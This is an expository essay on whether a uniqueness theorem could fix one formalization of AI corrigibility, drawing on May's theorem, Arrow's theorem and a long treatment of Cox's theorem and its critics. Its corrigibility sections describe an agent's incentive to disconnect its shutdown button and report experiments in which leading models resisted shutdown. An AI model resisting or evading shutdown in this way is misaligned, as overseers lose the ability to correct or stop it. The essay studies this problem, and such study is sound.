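# Could a uniqueness theorem single out one formalization of corrigibility?

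## Uniqueness theorems and the meaning of corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its makers, including shutdown and changes to its goals. Four researchers introduced the notion in 2015, and others have since formalized it in several ways without agreeing on one. Uniqueness theorems sometimes settle such disagreements by proving that everything meeting a stated set of conditions is the same object, up to relabelling. Cox's theorem, for example, derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning under uncertainty. Nobody appears to have published a uniqueness theorem for corrigibility. Whether one is possible depends on what such a theorem requires and how precisely corrigibility can be defined.

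### The parts of a uniqueness theorem

A uniqueness theorem has three parts:

1. a set of conditions that someone can state without naming the answer;
2. a proof that at least one object meets the conditions;
3. a proof that any two objects meeting them are the same, up to a stated relabelling.

A short example comes from voting theory. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) considered a group that chooses between two options. A voting rule assigns a result to every possible pattern of votes, either a win for one of the options or a tie. Majority rule is one such rule, and letting a single member decide is another. With three voters who cannot abstain, there are eight patterns of votes and three possible results for each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules.

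May required a rule to give a result for every pattern of votes, and added three further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them in their modern form:

- **Anonymity:** if members exchange votes with each other, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and a member moves towards it, that option wins.

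In the group of three, anonymity means that only the number of votes for an option matters. That number can be zero, one, two or three, and each count can have one of three results, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Neutrality requires the result for zero votes to be the reverse of the result for three, and the result for one to be the reverse of the result for two, which leaves nine rules. Positive responsiveness eliminates all of these except majority rule.

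*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives the proof for groups of any size, with abstentions allowed. If the two sides have equal votes and every vote is reversed, the result must reverse by neutrality. It must also stay the same by anonymity, because each side still has as many votes as before. Only a tie stays the same when reversed, so equal votes must produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for either side breaks the tie in that side's favour, and further votes for that side cannot undo the win.

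None of these conditions mentions a majority. Anyone could derive majority rule from the single condition that the option with more votes wins, but the proof would not persuade anyone who didn't already favour majority rule. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, discuss a remark on this point by the economist Philippe Mongin. Formally, a set of conditions and the only rule that meets them are two descriptions of the same thing, but the theorem is still informative because people can have reasons for accepting the conditions that they would not find by looking at the rule.

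The theorem also lets anyone who prefers an excluded rule see which condition to reject. Counting one member's vote twice breaks anonymity. Demanding a two-to-one margin for one option breaks neutrality, though this may be proper in a jury that presumes innocence. Requiring unanimity breaks positive responsiveness.

May's theorem needs very little relabelling. Two counting procedures that always produce the same result are the same rule, even if their instructions differ. Theorems about numerical scales need more, because switching units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the numbers but not what they measure.

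### When no object qualifies, or many do

The existence proof in the list above is easy to overlook, but it is needed because uniqueness holds trivially when nothing meets the conditions. A proof that nothing meets a given set of conditions is called an impossibility theorem, and the best-known one also concerns voting.

Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so pairwise majority voting produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The procedure must handle any individual rankings, always return a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator,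 and compare any two options using only voters' preferences between them. With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Conditions can also be too weak to single out one rule. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, extended May's conditions to three or more options and found that many rules satisfy them. Rules that award points by rank qualify whether a first place earns three points or ten, and the two versions can elect different winners. So they added a condition that removing options the rule did not choose must not change what it chooses. If the rule has to cover only elections where voters have strict preferences and one option beats every other head to head, exactly one rule meets all the conditions, and it picks that option. On almost any range of elections more than slightly wider, no rule meets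 them all. The same conditions can therefore yield a uniqueness theorem or an impossibility theorem, depending on the range of situations they have to cover. Anyone who proposes conditions on corrigibility has to specify that range as well.

### Lotteries, utility and gaps in preference

The formal literature on corrigibility deals with agents that choose under uncertainty, and takes its vocabulary from decision theory.

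A **lottery** is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. For example, a commuter who takes the bus might have a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 10 per cent chance of arriving half an hour late.

**Utility** is a numerical score for an outcome. If the commuter gives punctual arrival a score of 10 and late arrival 0, the bus has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A slow but reliable train has a certain score of 8, so the commuter takes the bus. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that scores outcomes this way and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. The scale is arbitrary. If we double every score and add 3, the bus has an expected utility of 21 and the train 19, so the commuter still takes the bus. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which action is best, so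 theorems about utility treat it as a harmless relabelling.

**Completeness** means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, a shopper is exactly indifferent between two identical tins of soup, so she would prefer either one if it were a penny cheaper. Arrow assumed that his voters' preferences meet this condition, and he called such preferences "connected".

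A **preferential gap** is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option. Someone choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a chef may prefer neither, even after one employer adds fifty dollars to the yearly salary. Completeness rules out such gaps, and an expected utility maximizer has none, because any two expected utilities are either equal or one is higher.

### The 2015 definition

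Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a ...", despite the incentives that rational agents have by default to resist. The four researchers (Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong) named four signs of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
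- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The default incentive to resist shutdown doesn't depend on a fear of death or a special drive to survive. Suppose a delivery agent scores one point per parcel and expects to deliver 100 more parcels if it stays on. There is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down before it delivers any. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it can expect 80 points. If it first disconnects the button, which takes as long as delivering five parcels, it can expect 95. An expected utility maximizer would therefore disconnect the button. The same reasoning applies to changes to its goals. An agent that learns that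 its programmers meant to give it a different utility function will still judge the proposed change by the function it has, and the change will usually look bad by that measure.

Soares and colleagues rejected the seemingly obvious remedy of penalizing tampering and deception, because the agent would then have a reason to search for forms of tampering that the penalty failed to cover. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to tamper or deceive.

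Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the default argument needs further assumptions about what an agent's goals are and how much weight each has. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people prefer, and staying switched on can serve one of them while conflicting with others. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In a test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models, the three most capable (all from 2025) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials in order to go on solving maths problems. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results matter for estimates of how dangerous present systems are, but they do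 not affect the arithmetic of the delivery agent, which holds for any agent that maximizes a single score and expects a higher one if it stays on.

Soares and colleagues built their formal model around that kind of agent. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, holds the scores that the agent should pursue if nobody presses the button. Another, U_S, holds the scores it should pursue after a press. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets at least these five desiderata:

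1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximizes U_N.

Desiderata 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. The delivery agent disconnected its button because shutdown was worth nothing to it. If it instead received 200 points for shutting down after a press, it would do better by provoking one. At exactly 100 points both incentives vanish, but that balance is hard to keep as the agent's prospects change. The example also shows that a relabelling can stop being harmless. On its own, U_S represents the same preference for shutting down whether the reward is 50 points or 200. Once a designer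 combines it with U_N, the size of the reward determines whether the agent tries to prevent a press or cause one. None of the constructions that Soares and colleagues tried met all five desiderata.

### From a list to a theorem

A desideratum is an informally stated property that someone wants. It becomes an axiom when someone states it precisely enough to use in a proof. In voting theory, this step is often easy. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that one can define anonymity using every possible reshuffling of the voters or only swaps of two voters, and that the same voting rules satisfy both definitions.

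The 2015 list of desiderata is partly unclear and partly disputed. Soares and colleagues saw a tension between Desideratum 4 and Desideratum 5, since keeping subagents obedient takes time and effort that a pure maximizer of U_N would spend elsewhere, and they could not say how much an agent should give up for it. The answer cannot be "at all costs", because the agent might then spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Halting the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent dismantles the work first, part of it must keep running for days. Thorstad leaves Desideratum 3 out of his own version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

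An exact version of the list may also be too strong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a certain class of environments, no agent maximizing a single stream of numerical reward can meet all five criteria.

If someone could make a list of conditions for corrigibility exact enough that only one formalism satisfied it, a designer who accepted the conditions would have to accept the formalism, and one who rejected the formalism would have to say which condition was wrong. Such a theorem would also give a precise form to the hope, described in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, that corrigibility has a compact core. It would not show that any system a company had actually trained met the conditions. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, argues that the main purpose of axiomatic work is to find out which conditions trade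 off against each other, and that singling out one solution matters less. If Thomson is right, a designer could learn a good deal from a failed attempt at uniqueness, provided it showed which conditions conflict.

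## How Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability

Statisticians disagree about what a probability is. Some define it as a frequency. If a box holds two white balls and one black, the probability of drawing a white ball is 2/3 because two thirds of a long series of draws come out white. Others treat probability as a measure of how strongly someone should expect an event, even one that can happen only once. The rules of probability follow from the frequency definition by simple counting, but it is less obvious why degrees of expectation should obey them. In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), the physicist Richard Cox set out to explain why they should, without using frequencies.

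One of Cox's examples came from number theory. Every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most n cubes, for some smallest n. Mathematicians had narrowed n down to between 4 and 8, and G. H. Hardy judged from calculations on numbers up to a million that it was almost certainly not 7 or 8. Because n has a single fixed value, we can't count how often it is 5 over repeated trials, but Hardy still weighed evidence about it much as a gambler weighs evidence about dice.

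The economist John Maynard Keynes had already treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, but he took several of its rules as axioms. Cox found these too complicated to serve as starting points, as if Euclid had listed Pythagoras's theorem among the axioms of geometry. He wanted assumptions that common sense would accept without thinking of dice or coloured balls, and he proposed two:

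- The plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its negation.
- The plausibility that two statements are both true depends only on the plausibility of one of them and the plausibility of the other if the first is true.

Cox illustrated the assumption about pairs of statements with a runner who hopes to reach a distant place and run back without stopping. To judge how plausible the whole trip is, we need to know how plausible it is that he gets there, and how plausible it is that he can run back once he has.

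Cox's proof also relied on assumptions that he did not list. In *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Van Horn (2003) collected the requirements from Cox and later authors into an explicit list of five and proved the theorem from them.

### Van Horn's five requirements

Van Horn writes (A | X) for the plausibility of a statement A given a state of information X, and (A | B, X) for its plausibility once the reasoner also learns that B is true. X may include weak evidence as well as facts known with certainty. The symbol ¬A means "not A", and A ∧ B means "A and B". At the start, a higher number means greater plausibility, and the numbers have no other meaning.

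- **R1, one number:** (A | X) is a single real number. It never exceeds a fixed top value T, which belongs to known truths.
- **R2, agreement with logic:** Logically equivalent statements have equal plausibility, and logical truths have plausibility T. Learning B and then C is the same as learning B ∧ C. If X is consistent and does not make ¬A certain, the reasoner can add A to X without contradiction.
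- **R3, negation:** (¬A | X) = S(A | X), where S is a function that never increases. A reasoner who becomes more confident in A therefore never becomes more confident in ¬A.
- **R4, universality:** Plausibilities can take values arbitrarily close to any in the allowed range, in any combination. In symbols, there is a set of values with no gaps between them such that, for any y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the set, some X gives (A₁ | X) = y₁, (A₂ | A₁, X) = y₂ and (A₃ | A₂, A₁, X) = y₃.
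- **R5, conjunction:** (A ∧ B | X) = F((A | B, X), (B | X)), where F is continuous and rises strictly whenever either input rises, except at the bottom of the scale.

Critics dispute R1, R4 and R5 in particular. Van Horn himself concedes that he cannot make a compelling case for every requirement.

Van Horn could only partly justify R5. The plausibility of A ∧ B might depend on any selection from four numbers: the plausibility of A, that of B, that of A given B, and that of B given A. Because "A and B" means the same as "B and A", only nine of the possible selections are different, and Van Horn eliminated five. For example, the plausibilities of A and B alone are not enough. If a coin is as likely to land heads as tails, "heads and tails" and "heads and heads" combine the same two numbers, but the first is impossible and the second just means "heads". The four remaining selections all include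 the pair in R5. Van Horn chose that pair because it was the simplest and many people find it intuitive, and he admitted that no argument forced the choice.

### From "and" to multiplication

R5 leaves the form of F open, but logic restricts it. Suppose C means "it will rain tomorrow", B means "the match will be cancelled" and A means "the club will refund the tickets". Let z be the plausibility of rain, y the plausibility of cancellation given rain, and x the plausibility of a refund given both.

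A reasoner can work out the plausibility of all three in two ways. She can first combine cancellation with rain, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in the refund, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or she can first combine refund and cancellation, both given rain, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in the rain, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Since A ∧ (B ∧ C) and (A ∧ B) ∧ C are equivalent, R2 requires the answers to agree:

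F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This is the associativity equation. R4 provides enough combinations of x, y and z for the equation to hold almost everywhere on the scale, and because F is continuous, it holds on the rest too.

Multiplication passes this test because x(yz) = (xy)z, but averaging fails it. With x = 0.2, y = 0.4 and z = 0.8, averaging y and z first gives 0.6, and averaging that with x gives 0.4. If we average x and y first, we get 0.3, and averaging that with z gives 0.55.

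A lemma by the mathematician János Aczél covers every function that passes. If F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that

g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y).

We can construct g the way we would mark a ruler. We pick any plausibility u between the bottom and top of the scale and mark it −1. Combining u with itself gives F(u, u), which we mark −2, and combining that with u again gives a value we mark −3. Associativity ensures that how we group the combinations makes no difference, so each mark belongs to one value. To mark the spaces between, we find the plausibility v for which F(v, v) = u, mark it −½, and repeat the halving as often as necessary. Continuity then determines the remaining marks.

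Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so Van Horn defines a new scale w(x) = e^g(x). On this scale, F is ordinary multiplication:

w(A ∧ B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X)

This is the product rule, and it determines both ends of the new scale. Adding a logical truth to a statement leaves its plausibility unchanged, so multiplying by the top value must change nothing, and the top value is 1. The bottom value must be 0. If it were 0.04, by R4 there would be statements A and B such that A has a value near 0.1 and B given A also has a value near 0.1. Their conjunction would then have a value near 0.01, which is below the bottom of the scale.

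### From "not" to the sum rule

Van Horn calls the values on the new scale "proto-probabilities". The proto-probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1. To fix this, he finds the value a statement has when it is exactly as plausible as its negation. R3 and R4 together ensure that there is one such value. He then raises every proto-probability to the power r that turns this value into ½, and calls the result p. The product rule still holds because (ab)ʳ = aʳbʳ.

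Let s be the function that takes the p-value of a statement to that of its negation. We know that s(½) = ½, and that applying s twice returns the original value, because "not not A" means A. Many curves besides s(x) = 1 − x have both properties, such as the one given by s(x) = 1 − 2x² for x ≤ ½ and s(x) = √((1 − x)/2) for x > ½.

Van Horn excludes the others by calculating the plausibility of one statement in two ways, as he did for conjunction. For example, if rain has a p-value of 0.8 and cancellation given rain has a p-value of 0.5, the product rule gives "it will rain and the match will go ahead" a p-value of 0.8 × s(0.5) = 0.4.

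The longer calculation starts with "rain and cancellation", whose value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so its negation has value s(0.4). If the negation is true, either the day is dry or it rains and the match goes ahead. A dry day has value s(0.8), or s(0.8)/s(0.4) given the negation, so rain with the match going ahead has value s(s(0.8)/s(0.4)) given the negation. Multiplying by s(0.4) gives its value without that condition. With s(x) = 1 − x, this is 0.6 × s(0.2/0.6) = 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4, as before. The rival curve gives about 0.386, so its two calculations give different answers.

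In general, if y is the value of B and x is the value of A ∧ B, the two calculations give

y · s(x/y) = s(x) · s(s(y)/s(x)).

The mathematician Jeff Paris proved that, for a continuous and strictly decreasing s with the properties above, the only solution is s(x) = 1 − x. This gives the sum rule:

p(¬A | X) = 1 − p(A | X)

Other familiar rules follow without further assumptions. "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false, and Cox used this to derive p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A ∧ B). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, follows from applying the product rule to A ∧ B and B ∧ A and setting the results equal.

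The argument so far shows what a system must look like if it meets the five requirements. The proof must also show that such a system exists, and ordinary probability theory is one. Van Horn treats each state of information as a probability distribution, and learning A as conditioning on A. S is then 1 − x and F is multiplication. R4 holds because, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, we can build a distribution over three statements that has those numbers as its conditional probabilities.

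Bruno de Finetti derived the same rules from the prices at which someone would buy or sell bets, as Terenin and Draper (2015) describe in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*.

### Unique up to rescaling

The theorem allows plausibility to be reported on scales other than probability. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), Cox compared the choice of scale to measuring the pitch of a staircase, where a builder can give the same steepness as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width. He pointed out that the square of the probability, its logarithm, or the probability multiplied by a hundred would measure plausibility just as well.

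Suppose that an agent reports the square of each probability:

| Statement | Probability | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| No rain | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Cancellation, given rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rain and cancellation | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The agent handles negation consistently by taking the square root of a report, subtracting it from 1 and squaring the result. It seems to break the sum rule because its reports for rain and no rain add up to only 0.68. Its reports obey the product rule as they stand, because 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16.

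Van Horn's construction recovers the probabilities without assuming in advance that the reports are squared probabilities. A statement that is as plausible as its negation gets a report of 0.25. The power that turns 0.25 into 0.5 is ½, so the construction takes the square root of every report.

If a reasoner finds "rain and cancellation" more plausible than "rain", no strictly increasing function can turn their plausibilities into probabilities. Such a function keeps every pair of statements in the same order, and a conjunction is never more probable than one of its parts.

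*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes the remaining freedom more narrowly, calling the probability calculus unique "up to a constant exponent". This is true if we require F to be multiplication and certainty to have the value 1, because the only relabellings that preserve both are powers. Cox's own derivation ends with such a power, in the equation p(A)ʳ + p(¬A)ʳ = 1 for some positive r, and he set r to 1 for convenience.

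The relabelling is harmless for reasoning about what is true, but formulas that use the numbers for other purposes have to change with the scale. A bet that gives 10 points with probability 0.5 has an expected value of 5, which is better than a certain 4. An agent that reports squared probabilities would put 0.25 into the same formula, get 2.5, and choose the certain 4 instead.

Like May's theorem, Cox's shows which condition someone has to reject in order to reject its conclusion. *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) used a version with seven properties to compare methods then popular in artificial intelligence. In one form of fuzzy logic, for instance, the plausibility of "A and B" is the lower of the plausibilities of A and B, which violates the paper's counterpart of R5.

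### What the theorem leaves open

Cox's theorem fixes how probabilities relate to each other but barely constrains their starting values. One forecaster can give rain a probability of 0.8 and another can give it 0.1 without either breaking a rule, as long as they give dry weather 0.2 and 0.9 respectively and revise their forecasts by Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. Similarly, a uniqueness theorem for corrigibility might fix how an agent combines the utility functions U_N and U_S but still leave designers to choose both functions.

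Sometimes the evidence does determine the probabilities. If exactly one of six outcomes must happen, and the evidence favours none of them over the others, each has a probability of 1/6. Cox thought such cases were rare outside games of chance, where people shuffle cards and shake dice to create them.

Cox rejected the idea that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of ½. If any two statements A and B both started at ½, the product rule would make the probability of A given B equal to that of B given A. But these probabilities can differ. For example, a dog is certainly a mammal, but a mammal may well not be a dog.

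The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who built a theory of inference on Cox's result, tried to derive starting probabilities from the symmetries of a problem. He required the probabilities to stay the same under any change to the problem that left a person's information the same. Van Horn notes that this does not always give a unique answer. A problem can have too few symmetries to narrow the candidates to one, or so many that no candidate satisfies them all, much as conditions on voting rules can be too weak or too strong.

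Van Horn later proved a theorem that does fix the numbers. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), he replaced the five requirements with four others, and no longer assumed that plausibilities are real numbers:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new term changes no plausibility that does not involve it.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
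- If the available information shows that A implies B but not that B implies A, A is less plausible than B.

Together these imply that the probability of a statement is the number of possible cases in which it is true, divided by the number of cases the information allows. Van Horn applied this to a puzzle about three boxes with two drawers each. One box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver in both, and one has one of each. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold. Six arrangements remain possible, and in four of them the box's other drawer also holds gold, so the probability is 2/3.

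The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected counting cases equally because a reasoner who did so would never learn from experience. However many white swans she had seen, she would still give the next one a ½ probability of being white. Van Horn replies that anyone who expects past swans to be evidence about future ones already has information that connects them, and should state it in the premise. With a suitable premise, counting cases can approximate the learning rule that Carnap proposed instead. The probabilities are therefore unique only once the premise is fixed, so two people who start with different premises can still disagree.

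## Objections to Cox's assumptions and the replies

Between them, critics have found reasons to reject all five of Van Horn's requirements. The most technical dispute concerns R4, the universality requirement.

### A belief function on twelve points

Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that Cox's theorem can fail without R4. He constructed a small system of beliefs that meets strong versions of Cox's other conditions but matches no probability distribution.

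The system has twelve possible outcomes in four groups of three, labelled a, b and c within each group. Each outcome has a weight. As in ordinary probability, the plausibility of a statement is the total weight of the outcomes that make it true, divided by the total weight of the outcomes that are still possible. Halpern's one change is that a tiny weight δ moves from a to b in the fourth group whenever all three of that group's outcomes are still possible.

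| Group | Weights of a, b and c | a, given a or b | a or b, given the group | a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern also multiplied each group's weights by a different power of ten, which makes no difference to comparisons within a group.

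By R5, the function F must combine the first two plausibilities in each row to give the third. Now take x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, and combine them in both orders:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(x, y), z) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

If F were associative, (3 − δ)/19 would have to equal 3/19, which is impossible because δ is greater than zero.

The system is otherwise well behaved. The plausibilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Halpern proved that F can be smooth, symmetric and, above the bottom of the scale, strictly increasing. He chose δ small enough that if one statement was more plausible than another before the change, it still is afterwards. But no relabelling can turn these plausibilities into probabilities, because it would turn F into multiplication, which is associative, and F is not.

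Cox's argument derives associativity from logic, but it requires the two groupings to agree only when x, y and z are the plausibilities along a chain of statements, such as rain, cancellation given rain, and a refund given both. No chain in Halpern's system has the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, because the pairs come from different groups, so the argument does not rule out a disagreement at those values.

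### Density and finite domains

Jeff Paris ruled out such examples in 1994 with a density assumption, which Van Horn used as the model for R4. Paris's assumption guarantees chains of statements whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The two groupings would agree for each chain and, because F is continuous, at the exact values too, so δ would have to be zero.

The density assumption can hold only if there are infinitely many events. Terenin and Draper point out that this excludes even the roll of two dice. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern objected that many domains in artificial intelligence are finite, and that he could see nothing natural about assuming density in them. Paris himself did not find the assumption very appealing.

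Cox's 1946 paper handles the gap differently, by explicitly assuming that F is associative for all values. Halpern first wrote that Cox had overlooked the gap, but withdrew the claim when Paul Snow pointed out this assumption. With it, the theorem can cover finite domains, but Halpern thought this made matters worse, because F must then satisfy an equation for plausibilities that no statement in the domain has, and the negation function S must satisfy a more complicated one. The only justification Halpern could find was that both equations provably hold for the values that do occur.

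Van Horn defended density on two grounds. He argued first that a logic of plausible reasoning should work in every domain, as ordinary logic does. Mathematicians would have made little progress if each new subject had needed new rules of inference. Suppose we apply Halpern's system to an urn of 19 balls, of which 11 are red, 5 of the red balls are large, and 3 of the large red balls are striped. The plausibility of red is 11/19, of large given red 5/11, and of striped given both 3/5. Combining these with Halpern's F gives "striped, large and red" a plausibility of either 3/19 or (3 − δ)/19, depending on the order in which we combine them.

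Van Horn also argued that even one finite domain allows infinitely many states of information. Suppose we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, and we ask whether it lies on the vertical side. There are two possible answers, but "yes" becomes more plausible as the triangle gets taller relative to its width. Each shape gives a different state of information, which can lead to a different plausibility.

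Halpern agreed that using one notion of belief in all domains was perhaps the most reasonable way to rescue the theorem. His remaining objection was that this rules out a scale with only finitely many degrees of belief. Van Horn replied that Halpern had not explained why anyone would want such a scale. One possible reason is practical, since a hospital might ask its staff to grade every diagnosis on five levels. But such a scale cannot satisfy R5 in general. If F is strictly increasing, two unrelated statements that are each "likely" must be less plausible together than either is alone, three must be less plausible still, and so on until no levels are left. Van Horn's reply is therefore strong for a general logic but weaker for a rule meant for one fixed system.

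### One number or two

R1 represents the plausibility of a statement by a single number. The statistician Glenn Shafer rejected this in his theory of belief functions, which gives each statement a degree of belief and a separate degree of doubt, defined as the degree of belief in the statement's negation. The two need not add up to 1.

Suppose a frost sensor works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives readings that have nothing to do with the weather. It reports frost. In Shafer's theory, this evidence can support a belief of 0.8 in frost and a belief of 0 in no frost, because there is no evidence against frost. The remaining 0.2 is assigned to neither. In probability theory, if frost had a probability of 0.8, no frost would have to have a probability of 0.2.

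Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade helped to develop, also uses two numbers. The possibility of a statement measures how compatible it is with the evidence, and its necessity measures how far the evidence rules out its negation. Someone with no evidence about a statement can give it a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. The first number doesn't determine the second in either theory, so both also conflict with R3, which requires the plausibility of a negation to depend only on that of the original statement.

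Shafer's main argument concerned ignorance. Most people have no idea whether there is life orbiting the star Sirius. If they express this by giving "life" and "no life" equal probabilities, each gets 1/2. But they could also distinguish three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Equal probabilities now give life only 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius. With a belief function, people can give zero belief to each possibility on either list and all their belief to the statement that one of the possibilities is true.

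Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information, an argument he thinks originated with Edwin Jaynes. If we ask separately whether there are planets and whether there is life, there are four combinations, and life occurs in two of them. The list of three leaves out "life without planets", so anyone who uses it knows that life needs planets. This extra information lowers the probability of life from 2/4 to 1/3.

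This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that one number can express everything Shafer wanted to express. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 after tossing a coin a thousand times has more evidence than someone who gives life near Sirius the same probability out of ignorance. A Bayesian can represent this difference by how readily each would change her mind, but must first choose a starting distribution. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have many ways to represent ignorance and have not agreed on one.

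Van Horn also makes a practical case for R1. Two-number theories are more complicated, and they do not fit the simple rule of maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone assigns a statement a belief of 0.3 and a doubt of 0.1. If we read these as limits on the statement's probability, that probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A bet that pays 10 points if the statement is true has an expected value between 3 and 9 points, and the theory needs a further rule to compare it with a guaranteed 5 points.

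Halpern calls R1 a strong assumption because it requires that, for any two statements, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Completeness is the corresponding condition on preferences. A theory that gives each statement separate numbers for belief and doubt has no obvious way to rank a statement with belief 0.3 and doubt 0.1 against one with belief 0.4 and doubt 0.5.

### How plausibilities combine

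Van Horn admitted that he had no compelling argument against the three larger alternatives to R5's pair of inputs. The engineer Myron Tribus had claimed to eliminate all three. He argued that two of them require the plausibility of something given contradictory information, and he left the third as an exercise for the student. Van Horn was not persuaded, because a reasoner can assign an arbitrary value whenever the information is contradictory.

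Jaynes argued more intuitively that if we consider B first, A matters only if B is true, so the plausibility of A on its own adds nothing. This makes the pair a natural choice of inputs, but does not show that a system with more inputs would be incoherent. Van Horn knew of no controversy over the choice, so this weakness has had little effect on the debate.

The condition that F is strictly increasing has been more disputed. If we weaken it to "nondecreasing", so that F may stay level when one input rises, then F(x, y) = min(x, y), the lower of the two inputs, also meets the requirements. It is continuous, and it is associative because the lowest of three numbers is the same however we group them. Dubois and Prade used this function, with S(x) = 1 − x, to construct beliefs on a finite domain that match no probability.

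No relabelling can turn the minimum into multiplication. Under the minimum, combining any value with itself gives the same value, as in min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6, but under multiplication only 0 and 1 behave this way. If we tried to mark out Cox's new scale with the minimum, the second mark would fall in the same place as the first.

Whether to allow the minimum depends on whether a conjunction must become more plausible when one of its parts does. Suppose a plan needs both permission and funding. Permission has plausibility 0.3, and funding given permission has plausibility 0.5. If the plausibility of funding given permission rises to 0.7, the minimum stays at 0.3. Someone who judges a plan by its weakest part may find that acceptable. Many people think the plan has become more plausible, but Van Horn acknowledges that others disagree.

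*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) puts the same choice into a set of axioms modelled on Cox's, with F continuous and nondecreasing. It argues that choosing the minimum leads to possibility theory, while choosing multiplication and requiring the plausibilities of exclusive statements to add up leads to probability. The claim about possibility theory needs some care, because one of the axioms gives the negation of any statement with plausibility 1 a plausibility of 0, but in possibility theory both a statement and its negation can have a possibility of 1. The example still shows that these axioms do not select multiplication without a further condition.

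### Classical logic

R2 requires plausibilities to agree with classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Colyvan (2004) examined these logical assumptions in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* and concluded that the theorem does not show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

The objection applies to the step of the proof that assumes "not not A" means A. In intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use, a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. Showing that "not A" leads to a contradiction does not prove A in this logic, so the step fails.

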